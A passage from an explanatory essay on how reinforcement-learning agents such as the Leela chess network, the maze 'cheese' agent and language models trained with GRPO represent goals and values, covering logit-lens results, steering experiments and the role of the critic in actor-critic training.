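where each c is the value of a concept, each w is its weight, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. When the concepts were differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled close to the piece values in chess textbooks after 128,000 steps. With Stockfish's broader concepts, material started to predict the value output at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000.

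The c's in this formula come from Stockfish and piece counts, not from AlphaZero's activations. The fit therefore shows that the value estimate rises and falls with material and king safety, but not that the value head computes the estimate from internal representations of these features. The probes examine activations, but they measure only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues stress.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracts chess concepts that humans do not already have from AlphaZero's activations and keeps those that another AI agent can learn. Four top grandmasters then studied example positions to see whether they could understand and apply the concepts. If others can learn and apply a concept, it contains usable chess knowledge, which a probe alone does not show. AlphaZero's own choice of move might still not depend on it.

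### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to examine which move Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped early. Each of Leela's 15 layers adds its output to the activations it receives and then rescales the result. To apply the lens at a given layer, the researchers set the outputs of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling, and used the policy head to compute move probabilities from the resulting activations. In normal play, the policy head receives only the final activations, so these intermediate choices are hypothetical.

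The researchers ran a tournament between the versions, in which each version always played its most probable move. The table gives some of the Elo ratings from the tournament, the standard measure of chess strength. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Where the computation stops | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
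| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly in the early layers, hardly changes in the middle layers, and rises steeply at the end. The last layer alone adds about 600 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97 percent under the usual Elo formula.

The most probable move often changes from layer to layer, even when the network ends up with the right one. In one puzzle, a knight sacrifice leads to mate on the next move. The sacrifice is the top choice at layer 6, falls behind a bad queen check at layers 9 and 10, recovers, and then falls behind a rook move at layer 12. The full network gives the sacrifice a probability of 87.5 percent.

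### Forgotten puzzles

In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten, the correct move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one example, the player can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The capture has a probability of 88.3 percent at layer 12, 30.6 percent at layer 13 and 5.8 percent in the final output, where the top choice is a quiet queen retreat to c8, with 37.0 percent.

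To collect such cases, the team used filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, but required the correct first move to be the top choice at an intermediate layer and not in the final output. This produced 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the full network solved. The team repeated the look-ahead tests on the 8,648 puzzles. Forgetting also occurs in four other Leela networks of various sizes.

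In the forgotten puzzles, 77 percent of the correct first moves are checks and 78 percent are captures (many are both). The network replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68 percent of cases. Almost half of the winning lines end in checkmate.

The network can rank a correct move first in an early layer without having worked out the solution. The queen capture on f1, for example, is already the top choice at layer 0, where the network tends to favour captures of any kind. A puzzle can therefore meet the definition of "forgotten" even if the network never solved it.

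The look-ahead tests provide better evidence. Patching the square where the player's second move lands had an unusually large effect in 86 percent of the forgotten puzzles that the team could test this way. In the f1 puzzle, removing the single look-ahead weight in attention head L12H12 lowered the final probability of the capture from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. Look-ahead still raises the final probability of the right move, but not enough to make it the top choice.

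The researchers also checked how much the intermediate solutions depend on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. Removing the weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9 percent of them, compared with 9.8 percent when they removed all the head's other weights. Removing both the L12H12 weight and the corresponding weight in a head one layer later raised the figure to 44.4 percent. These are lower bounds, because the information may travel by other routes. In some of the remaining puzzles, however, simpler rules of thumb may have been enough to rank the correct move first.

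### The shift towards safer play

To find out what displaces the correct move, Sandmann and colleagues measured which of Stockfish 8's concepts each layer's choices tend to improve. For a concept c, such as the safety of the player's own king, they calculated

preference for c = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)].

Here π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. Suppose there are only two legal moves, one that raises king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and one that lowers it by 10. If a layer gives them probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, its preference is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. If a later layer gives them 90 and 10 percent, its preference is 17.

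The team averaged this measure over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. In the late layers, these preferences weaken and the preferences for protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats grow, until all four are at similar levels. The last layers thus make the network less aggressive, though the absolute sizes of the preferences are hard to compare because some concepts are zero in many positions.

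The researchers then tested whether this shift causes the forgetting. For each concept and layer, they found the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the full network's preference for that concept. Averaging over positions and squares gave a steering vector v of 768 numbers, and they changed the activations h on every square to

h′ = h + α × n × v,

where v has length 1, n is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and α is the strength.

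In the best setting, the team steered the network against reducing the opponent's threats, at layer 13 with α = −0.5, a large edit half the typical size of the activations. On 10,000 general puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent, well above the result with random vectors. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The team chose this setting using only the general puzzles. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7 percent of the large set of forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that appeared in both sets.

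That is strong evidence that a general bias towards safer moves contributes to the forgetting, but weaker evidence that steering simply removes an override. With the same edit, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward forcing moves, so almost anything that makes the network more aggressive should help it solve them.

The steering vectors might also just promote captures and checks. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each concept distinguishes these moves from others. Concepts that distinguished them better tended to steer better, but three of the four safety-related concepts steered considerably better than this relationship predicted. The exception was the safety of the player's own king.

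Steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles from the general set. In these, the probability of the correct move stayed close to its usual level through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain appeared only in the last layer. The edit seems to have had little effect on the network's search for a solution, but changed how much weight the solution received at the end.

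### What the value head adds

In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the value head estimates a higher chance of winning for the player after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The researchers obtained these estimates by playing each move on the board and running the network again on the new position. The policy head chooses from the original position, where the value head does not predict a win either, so the comparison does not show that the policy head had a correct evaluation and failed to use it. The table shows the value head's average estimates in percent.

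| Value head's estimate | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Win, before the move | 21.6 | 63.0 |
| Draw, before the move | 42.1 | 21.6 |
| Loss, before the move | 36.3 | 15.4 |
| Win, after the correct move | 75.6 | 88.6 |

In the f1 puzzle, the value head puts the chance of winning at 1.4 percent before the capture and 99.8 percent after it.

The low estimates before the move make sense if the value head predicts what will happen given the moves the policy is likely to make. For a fixed policy, the value of a position s should equal the average value of the positions its moves lead to:

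V(s) = Σ π(m) × V(s after m).

On the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average win probability of 23.0 percent, close to the direct estimate of 21.6 percent. The correct move has an average probability of 16.9 percent, and the value head estimates that it wins about 76 percent of the time, so it contributes 12.8 of the 23 points. The two heads are therefore consistent on average at the puzzle position. The disagreement appears one move later, when the win is easier to detect from the board.

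### An error by the training target's standard

Leela's policy learns to imitate the results of a search, so it might have dropped the winning moves because the search would have dropped them too. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on every puzzle and compared the resulting training target with the network's choices.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
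|---|---|---|
| Training target's probability for the correct move (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Probability at layer 13 (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Probability in the final output (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles where layer 13 is closer to the target than the final output | 77.5% | 7.3% |

The training target favours the correct move in 99.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, so the override is an error by the standard the policy was supposed to learn. The researchers think these positions most likely never came up in training, and that the network carried over a bias towards safety that usually helps it.

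The contrast between the columns is partly a result of how the team sorted the puzzles, which was by whether the final output was right. The tournament is a fairer test of the last layer, and it shows that the layer makes the network much stronger overall. The training target does not independently confirm the value head's evaluation either, because the search uses the value head to score most of the positions it reaches.

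### Which state shows what the system is after

The look-ahead solution, the leaning towards safety and the value estimate each have some claim to express what Leela is after.

The look-ahead solution can be seen as a goal representation because the network identifies a specific winning line, and this information raises the probability of the line's first move even when another move ends up with the highest probability. But the detected line is closer to a belief than a goal, since a network trained to lose would also need to detect it.

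The leaning towards safety is a better candidate for a motive because it affects which move the network chooses. Editing it also comes closer than using the cheese vector to changing how much something counts without changing where it is. Applying the same vector to every square shifts choices in thousands of different positions, and the layer 2 experiment suggests that the network still finds the solutions much as before.

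In the f1 puzzle, the quiet queen move resembles moves that are usually safe, but the value head gives the player a 98.9 percent chance of losing after it. A habit of favouring certain kinds of move would therefore explain the choice better than a desire for safety. The mouse similarly goes to the top-right corner whether or not there is any cheese there. Sandmann and colleagues have not worked out how the network implements this leaning, so they can't yet tell whether one internal state controls it.

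The value estimate is closest to what the network was trained for, since it predicts the result of the game and rises sharply once a winning move is on the board. If the network compared these estimates across its possible moves, it would have a good reason to play the mating queen move to f1. Without search, it makes no such comparison, and its estimate for the current position largely reflects the moves to which it already gives high probability.

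With search switched on, the value estimates help to choose the move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on the number of positions it could examine. It played the correct first move in 53.7 percent of them with a limit of 8 positions, 92.0 percent with 128 and 99.1 percent with 2,048. The value head is not solely responsible for these results, because the search scores checkmates directly from the rules. Still, for the engine as a whole, expected results are the best guide to its goal, and the policy's bias towards safety mostly delays the winning move. For the network alone, that bias better predicts its moves in these puzzles, though it looks more like a habit than a goal.

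## What the critic contributes and whether the evidence isolates the policy

When Leela plays without search, the output of its value head doesn't affect the move, and the same is true of a plain PPO agent after training. On the policy-only view, this is because the critic is a training aid and all the desire-like states belong to the policy. The mathematics of policy gradients supports part of that view. But real critics do more than the simplest theory describes, and the studies of mazes, Sokoban and chess all examined layers that serve both the policy and the critic.

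### The critic as a baseline

A return means little without something to compare it with. In an example from Bista, the same reward is good when network traffic is heavy but poor when it is light. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, makes no such comparison. It raises the probability of each action in proportion to the return G that followed, so its average update to the policy's parameters is the average of G × ∇log π(a|s), where ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely in state s.

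A critic lets the algorithm use G − V(s) instead. Subtracting this baseline leaves the average push unchanged, because its total contribution is zero:

Σ π(a|s) V(s) ∇log π(a|s) = V(s) Σ ∇π(a|s)

= V(s) ∇Σ π(a|s) = V(s) ∇1 = 0.

The first line uses π∇log π = ∇π, and the second uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. V(s) comes out of the sum because it is the same for every action. The proof doesn't require V(s) to be accurate, so any other number that depends only on the state would also leave the average unchanged.

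The gain is in the noise. Suppose a policy chooses "left" or "right" with equal probability, "right" earns 1, "left" earns 0, and the baseline is 0.5. With softmax, the gradient of log π with respect to the preference for "right" is 0.5 after "right" and −0.5 after "left". (The corridor mouse followed a simpler rule, which adjusted only the preference for the action it had taken.)

| Action drawn | Push on "right" without baseline | Push on "right" with baseline |
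|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Left | 0 × (−0.5) = 0 | (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0.0625 | 0 |

With the baseline, every trial produces the same correct update, including trials in which the policy goes left, from which it would otherwise learn nothing. In larger problems the variance rarely drops to zero, but a good baseline can still greatly reduce the amount of experience needed.

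After training there are no more updates, so the baseline has no further use. In the earlier example of a trunk that outputs 256 numbers, a linear value head has 256 weights and a constant. The policy head doesn't take the value head's output as input, so deleting those 257 numbers would leave every action probability unchanged.

### What training rewards and what the policy pursues

If the reward and the critic only adjust the policy, the policy need not pursue either of them. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. Turner expects that reinforcement learning usually won't produce agents whose main goal is reward. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations by strengthening the computation that produces them, and that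 computation need not represent reward.

Turner argues that selecting for agents that collect a lot of reward need not produce agents that aim for reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such.

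Ringer applies the same reasoning to CoinRun. When the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, rewarding the agent for reaching it selects for both "move towards the coin" and "always move right", so it isn't surprising if the agent learns the second. The maze mouse fits this pattern because its training reward coincided with both the cheese and the top-right part of the maze.

Both essays are about reward, but their reasoning readily applies to a critic used as a baseline. The prediction error determines the direction and size of an update, and the policy network never receives it as an input. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic and the policy generalised differently in CoinRun. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. An agent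 that pursued what its critic valued most should have stayed at the wall or gone back to it.

This result is good evidence that one can't infer an agent's aim from its critic, even when the critic and policy share a trunk. It is weaker evidence that the policy has an aim of its own, because "keep moving right" could be a habit. The agent had also never passed through a wall before, so both its value estimates and its moves could be poor guesses there.

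Turner acknowledges some of the argument's limits. A note added in 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, so it does not cover Leela's training on search results. Turner also accepts that reward can become an agent's goal, particularly when training covers many tasks and thoughts about reward are useful in all of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* develops a similar idea, that training might favour a single goal that applies in every context because it reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought more often.

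That possibility matters less for the game-playing networks, each of which learned only one game. A maze network that responds to cheese can already succeed in every training maze, so a separate concept of reward would add nothing. But this argument doesn't establish what the network pursues instead, or whether it pursues anything, so researchers have to examine the network to find out.

### When the critic's errors shape the policy

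The baseline proof covers only the critic's estimate for the state before the action. Most actor-critic algorithms also use the critic's estimate for a later state, which is called bootstrapping. In the prediction error r + γV(s′) − V(s), the term V(s) cancels on average, but V(s′) does not, because the next state depends on the action.

For example, suppose "left" leads to a state worth 1 and "right" to a state worth 0, with no immediate reward and no discounting. The critic wrongly estimates these values as 0.2 and 0.6. If the policy chooses each action half the time, the average push on its preference for "right" is a quarter of the difference between the estimates, or 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.1. With the true values it would be −0.25. The policy therefore learns to prefer "right", the worse action, until the critic's estimates improve.

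PPO reduces this risk by averaging over estimates of different lengths. An n-step estimate sums the next n rewards, then adds the critic's value for the state reached. PPO gives each estimate the weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 it uses the whole return, with the critic only as a baseline, and at λ = 0 it uses only the one-step prediction error.

Langosco and colleagues set λ to 0.95. If the mouse reaches the cheese T steps after a move, and the batch includes the rest of the episode, the estimates that contain the actual reward have a combined weight of 0.95ᵀ⁻¹. This is 63 percent for cheese 10 steps away but only 8 percent for cheese 50 steps away. The remaining weight falls on estimates that end with a prediction from the critic.

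The critic could have contributed to the mouse's habit of going to the top-right corner. Early in training, it may have learned that squares near that corner have high value, since the cheese was always nearby, and bootstrapping would then have strengthened moves towards them. This is a conjecture, but one could test it by retraining the agent and checking whether V(s) rises near the corner, in mazes without cheese, before the mouse develops the habit.

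A critic can also influence which experiences the policy learns from. Garcin and colleagues found that an actor with its own network carried 37 percent more information about state value than the shared network did, even though its features were not trained on value error. They considered two explanations. The critic's prediction errors might have trained the actor to extract more value information from its observations, or the updates might have led the policy into parts of the game where the observations contained more of that information.

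To decide between them, they measured the proportion of the available value information that ended up in the actor's features:

C = I(Z;V) / I(O;V).

I(Z;V) is the mutual information between the actor's features and the value, and I(O;V) is the mutual information between the observations and the value. In a hypothetical case, I(O;V) starts at 2 units and I(Z;V) at 1, so C is one half. If the actor became better at extracting value information, I(Z;V) might rise to 1.37 while I(O;V) stayed at 2, and C would go up. If the observations became more informative, I(O;V) might rise to 2.74 and I(Z;V) to 1.37, and C would stay at one half.

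C did not change significantly, and the observations did contain more value information when the networks were separate. This supports the second explanation, at least for PPO, so the extra value information in the actor is not evidence that it had learned to evaluate states better. Garcin and colleagues also trained the critic on additional objectives, which changed the data the policy collected and generally made the agent perform worse.

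These results don't contradict the baseline proof, which concerns the average gradient when the algorithm uses full returns. PPO instead bootstraps, clips its updates and learns from finite batches. Its updates are also noisy, and changing the baseline changes which ones the policy receives. If the policy then ends up in a different part of the game, it learns from different data. The critic is still a training aid, but it can affect what kind of policy training produces.

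### Critics that help choose moves

In Leela's full engine, the value head contributes to every move. The search scores each move by adding its average value estimate to a bonus based on the policy head's probability. If all the value estimates were the same constant, only the bonus would differ between moves, and the search would distribute its tries roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. Out of 800 tries, a move with a probability of 0.6 would get about 480, and one with a probability of 0.05 would get about 40.

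The engine would then mostly play the move the policy head ranked highest, though it could still find a better one when the search reached a checkmate or another result that follows directly from the rules. In most positions, though, the search needs the value head's ratings to find a good move that the policy head gave a low probability. In 97.0 percent of Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles, for instance, the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the network's choice.

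The same thought experiment shows how much the policy's training depends on the critic. The policy head learns to match the share of search tries each move receives. If the value estimates were constant, those shares would be close to the policy's own output, so the policy would learn to imitate itself except where the rules settled the result. In a PPO agent, by contrast, the rewards would still distinguish good actions from bad ones if the baseline were constant.

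Whether this refutes the policy-only view depends on how we define Leela's policy. If the policy is only the trunk and the policy head, the view is false for the full engine, because the value head also helps decide the move. If the policy is the whole procedure that turns a position into a move, including the search and the value head, the view is true, but only because this definition makes the critic part of the policy. The dispute is about more than definitions only for agents that act without using their critic, such as the maze mouse and the Sokoban agent.

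### Layers that serve two heads

Even in those agents, researchers have not examined the policy by itself. Langosco and colleagues state that in all their environments, including the maze, the actor and critic are small networks on top of a shared convolutional network. The layer that Mini and colleagues edited is about halfway through that shared network.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the retitled version of their paper on the Sokoban network's plans, describes the same arrangement for that network. Leela's two heads also share a trunk.

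In the maze and Sokoban networks, and in Leela without search, the value head's output doesn't affect the move, so an edit to the trunk that changes the move must act through the policy head. The edits to the cheese channels are therefore evidence that the policy uses information about the cheese's position. They don't show whether the critic uses the same information, or whether the network learned it partly because it was useful for the critic's predictions.

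Measuring only the mouse's moves can't show whether an edit to the trunk also changes the value estimate. Suppose an edit adds 1 to one of the trunk's output activations. If the policy head's weight from that activation to "right" is 2, the score for "right" rises by 2. The mouse moves the same way whether the value head's weight on that activation is 0, which leaves the value estimate unchanged, or 1.5, which raises it by 1.5.

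The cheese's position is certainly useful to the maze critic. Because of discounting, the correct value falls slightly with each extra step to the cheese, so the value head needs some information about the path there. The policy needs similar information to select turns. The value and policy objectives could both have helped produce the cheese channels, and the published edits don't show how much each contributed.

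The look-ahead results of Jenner and colleagues also hold for the value estimates of the chess network Leela, and the Sokoban network's value head may count the squares on the planned paths. If both findings are right, the look-ahead and plan states are not exclusive to the policy, though one could still say they belong to it because they help choose the move.

### Experiments that would separate the policy

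The most direct solution is to give the actor and critic separate networks. If cheese channels still appeared in the actor's network, they could not have come from training on the value error, because that error would never have adjusted the network's weights. This would take modest compute, since each training run by Langosco and colleagues took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor. Separating the networks also need not make the agent worse. Garcin and colleagues found that PPO agents with separate networks outperformed agents with a shared network four times as large.

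To support the claim that only the policy has such a representation, researchers would also have to search the critic's network and find nothing similar. They would probably find some information about the cheese there, since the critic needs it to predict value. A better test might be to look for internal states that influence the policy's choices and have no counterpart in the critic, such as one that makes the mouse favour the corner.

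Some agents with two networks are still unsuitable for testing what a policy develops by itself. Garcin and colleagues also studied phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that periodically trains the actor's network to predict value through an additional head. PPG's designers added this training because value information in the actor can improve learning, so finding that information there would be little evidence that a policy develops it without such training.

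A second approach keeps the shared trunk but blocks the value gradients from reaching it, so the critic's error adjusts only the value head. The trunk then learns features only for the policy's objective, and the value head becomes a kind of probe. If the head still predicts returns well, the policy's features contain information about value. The shared version of PPG wouldn't isolate the policy, because it blocks these gradients for much of training but lets them through in periodic phases.

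Neither approach removes all of the critic's influence, since the policy's updates still depend on the critic's value estimates. Researchers would have to study networks trained without a critic to rule out this influence.

The easiest experiment requires no retraining. A researcher could subtract the cheese vector in the existing maze network and record V(s) as well as the action probabilities. The same check would help to distinguish hiding the cheese from weakening its pull. If the mouse changed its route but V(s) stayed the same, the edit would have affected something more specific to the policy.

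The comparison should use the value head's output rather than the return the edited agent gets. An edit that keeps the mouse away from the cheese lowers its true expected return, whether or not the value head's output changes. Repeating the experiment layer by layer would also be useful. Edits in the early layers should affect both heads, because both depend on detecting the cheese. At the end of the trunk, the researcher could look for activations with a large weight in one head and almost none in the other.

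### Why value information in a policy can be cheap

Even in a fully separate policy network, finding information about value might mean very little, because a policy's action probabilities already contain some. This is easiest to show for a policy that maximises expected return plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, as many algorithms encourage. The bonus is α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. In a given state, the policy maximises

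Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − α Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

where log is the natural logarithm and Q(s,a) includes any bonuses in later states. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't bring any gain. This requires Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) to be the same for every action. If we call that shared number V(s), then

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α.

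Averaging Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) over actions sampled from the policy gives the expected return plus the entropy bonus, which is the state's value under the maximum-entropy objective.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and α = 1. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.22 and −1.61, so the first action's Q is 1.39 higher than the second's. But the probabilities don't determine V(s). The two Q values are −0.22 and −1.61 if V(s) is 0, and 9.78 and 8.39 if V(s) is 10. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, because adding the same amount to every Q value doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

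For a policy of this kind, a probe that recovers the differences in Q between actions may only have recovered the action probabilities. Any policy network must compute these, so the probe would not show that the network evaluates its options before choosing. The same caution applies to the Sokoban path activations, which rank moves and guide behaviour without tracking how much reward each path will bring.

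The formula also fits a policy to endless different goals. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose any function V of the state. If each action leads to a single next state s′, define the reward as

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′).

Then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s′) = α log π(a|s) + V(s), which is the identity above rearranged. The policy is therefore optimal for this reward, whichever V we picked. So we can't determine from a policy's behaviour in one environment alone which reward it is optimizing, or whether it represents a reward.

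Real agents meet the conditions of the identity only approximately. They rarely reach the optimum, and PPO usually applies its entropy bonus to the current choice without counting future bonuses in the return. When the bonus is small, a strong preference in the network's output need not mean that the network represents a large difference in value. Langosco and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01. If the identity held exactly with that value of α, an 80-to-20 split would correspond to a gap of only about 0.014 in Q, measured in the rescaled rewards they used for training.

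Information about V(s) is harder to dismiss, since the action probabilities don't determine it. An agent often doesn't need this information to act well, and in the assembly-line example from Garcin and colleagues, the policy can act perfectly without it. Conversely, the most compressed representation for predicting value doesn't contain enough information to choose the right action. A policy limited to that representation would do best to reject every part, because accepting a defective one ends the episode.

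If a policy network nevertheless contains information about V(s), that information may come directly from the observations, as the results on data collection suggest. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher would have to edit the part of the activations that carries V(s) and see whether the agent's choices change, for example whether it abandons a plan when the edited value is low.

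## Goal and value representations in networks trained without a critic

Researchers can test whether goal or value representations depend on a critic by studying networks trained without one. Some of these networks learn from rewards with a simpler baseline, and others learn by copying recorded behaviour. Many language models are trained in both ways, which makes results from them harder to interpret.

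### Comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains a language model on rewards without a critic. The AI company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as an alternative to PPO that uses fewer computing resources. The critic for a language model is typically as large as the model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

GRPO has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each answer with the group. If answer i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

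Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

This advantage enters the same clipped objective as in PPO, together with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question four times, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. If only the first answer is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The first answer's advantage is 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. The table shows how the advantages change with the number of correct answers.

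| Correct answers out of four | Group mean | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | none wrong |

GRPO removes the critic but keeps a baseline, the group mean, which it recalculates from fresh answers each time, so no network has to learn to predict it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this mean approximates V(s). In the first row, 0.25 is a rough estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly.

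GRPO also provides less detailed feedback than a critic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an answer. A critic can indicate which step of a long answer raised its expected reward.

The rewards can come from a simple program, but many developers use a reward model, a separate network that learns to score finished answers, usually from human judgements. Training then involves a learned evaluator even though it has no critic.

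### Maze solvers that copy shortest paths

Networks can be trained by imitation, without rewards or a critic. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on mazes written as text. Each text lists which squares connect, then the start, the target and the shortest path between them. The networks learn to continue the text one token at a time. The researchers focused on a network with about 1.2 million parameters, trained on mazes without forks, and one with about 9.6 million, trained on mazes with forks.

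In the larger network, linear probes could reconstruct the maze's walls from the activations at a single token, the marker just before the path. The smaller network had no clear linear map of this kind, but one of its attention heads consistently attended to the marker after the target's coordinates. The researchers hypothesise that a later head uses this to look up the target and choose a direction at forks. They did not test this by intervention.

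On 6×6 mazes with forks, 94.5 percent of the smaller network's paths ended at the target, but only 37.5 percent avoided walls. For the larger network, the figures were 99.2 and 84.0 percent. Every training text ends with the target's coordinates and an end marker, so the networks may have learned to finish texts this way without pursuing the target.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) also intervened on the networks' activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features represented a connection between two particular squares. When the researchers switched on a feature for a connection the maze didn't have, the network often planned a path through it, in 35 percent of cases for one of the two networks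 they studied. Switching features on generally worked better than switching them off.

These edits changed the network's map of the maze but not the target given in the prompt. They show that the network uses its map, but neither study edited a representation of the target, so the evidence for a goal representation is much weaker than it is for the maze mouse.

### A chess network that copies people

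In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer network on 16 million human chess games. Both learned to predict the next character from the written moves alone. The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time.

Linear probes on the larger network identified the contents of each square with 99.6 percent accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen picked a piece it was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations, leaving the list of moves in the input unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from 40.5 to 92.0 percent.

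Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, while a probe on an untrained network reached 69.3 percent. Karvonen then made a steering vector for skill, for example by subtracting the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games. The table gives the larger network's win rate, in percent, against the weakest setting of Stockfish.

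| Starting position | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

A state that controlled how much the network pursued winning could produce these results. Karvonen gives a simpler explanation for the second row. Twenty random moves look like the work of weak players, so the network predicts weak moves, and adding the vector makes it predict stronger ones. On this reading, the vector represents the player's ability. One could test whether the vector changes the network's goal by checking whether subtracting it makes the network play to lose or just blunder more often.

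The chess network was never rewarded for winning, but most of the people whose games it was trained on were trying to win. If it predicts their moves well, it will reproduce behaviour that serves their goal, and it may represent that goal because doing so improves its predictions. The players also learned chess with brains whose dopamine signals resemble reward prediction errors, so something like a critic may have helped produce the training data even though the network had none. The maze transformers are a clearer test of whether goal representations can form without a critic, because their training data contained only computed shortest paths.

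In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to predict whether a robot would succeed at its task from the activations of policies trained by imitation. The probes worked even though the policies' training never involved estimating reward. But they also worked on DINOv2 and CLIP, general-purpose image networks that do not control robots, so much of the information about success may come from the camera images.

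The researchers also used a probe to choose among actions proposed by one of the policies. This raised the success rate on a plate-pushing task from 26.7 to 44.3 percent, but it did not improve results on every task. The probe acted as a critic added after training, using information about success in the policy's activations that the policy itself had apparently not fully used.

### Expected success in language models

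A language model can be treated as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, define the value of a partial answer as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues. They trained small nonlinear probes to predict this value from a model's activations and found that less than 1 percent of the activations, which they call value neurons, were enough.

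Before the model starts its answer, the probe predicts only modestly well whether the answer will be correct. Its average AUC across four models and two sets of questions was 0.67. AUC is the chance that the probe rates a question the model will answer correctly above one it won't, so guessing would score 0.5. Question length alone scored 0.62, so the probe may partly be measuring how hard the question looks. At the end of an answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

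To test whether the model needs these neurons, the researchers set 1 percent of the activations in one layer to zero and repeated this for four layers. The model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations left it at 74.6 percent. In one of the four layers, zeroing the selected activations hardly affected recall of facts. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the selected activations may be unusually large. The results also don't show that the model failed because it had lost an estimate of its chances of success, since the same neurons may carry other information needed for reasoning.

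That model had been through reinforcement learning, so the researchers also looked for value neurons in the original model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and in another version trained with rewards. At the strictest cut-off, the original shared about 44 percent of its value neurons with each trained version, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. Reinforcement learning, with or without a critic, doesn't seem to have created these neurons. But the comparison covers only the neurons' locations, and the deletion tests used a model trained with rewards.

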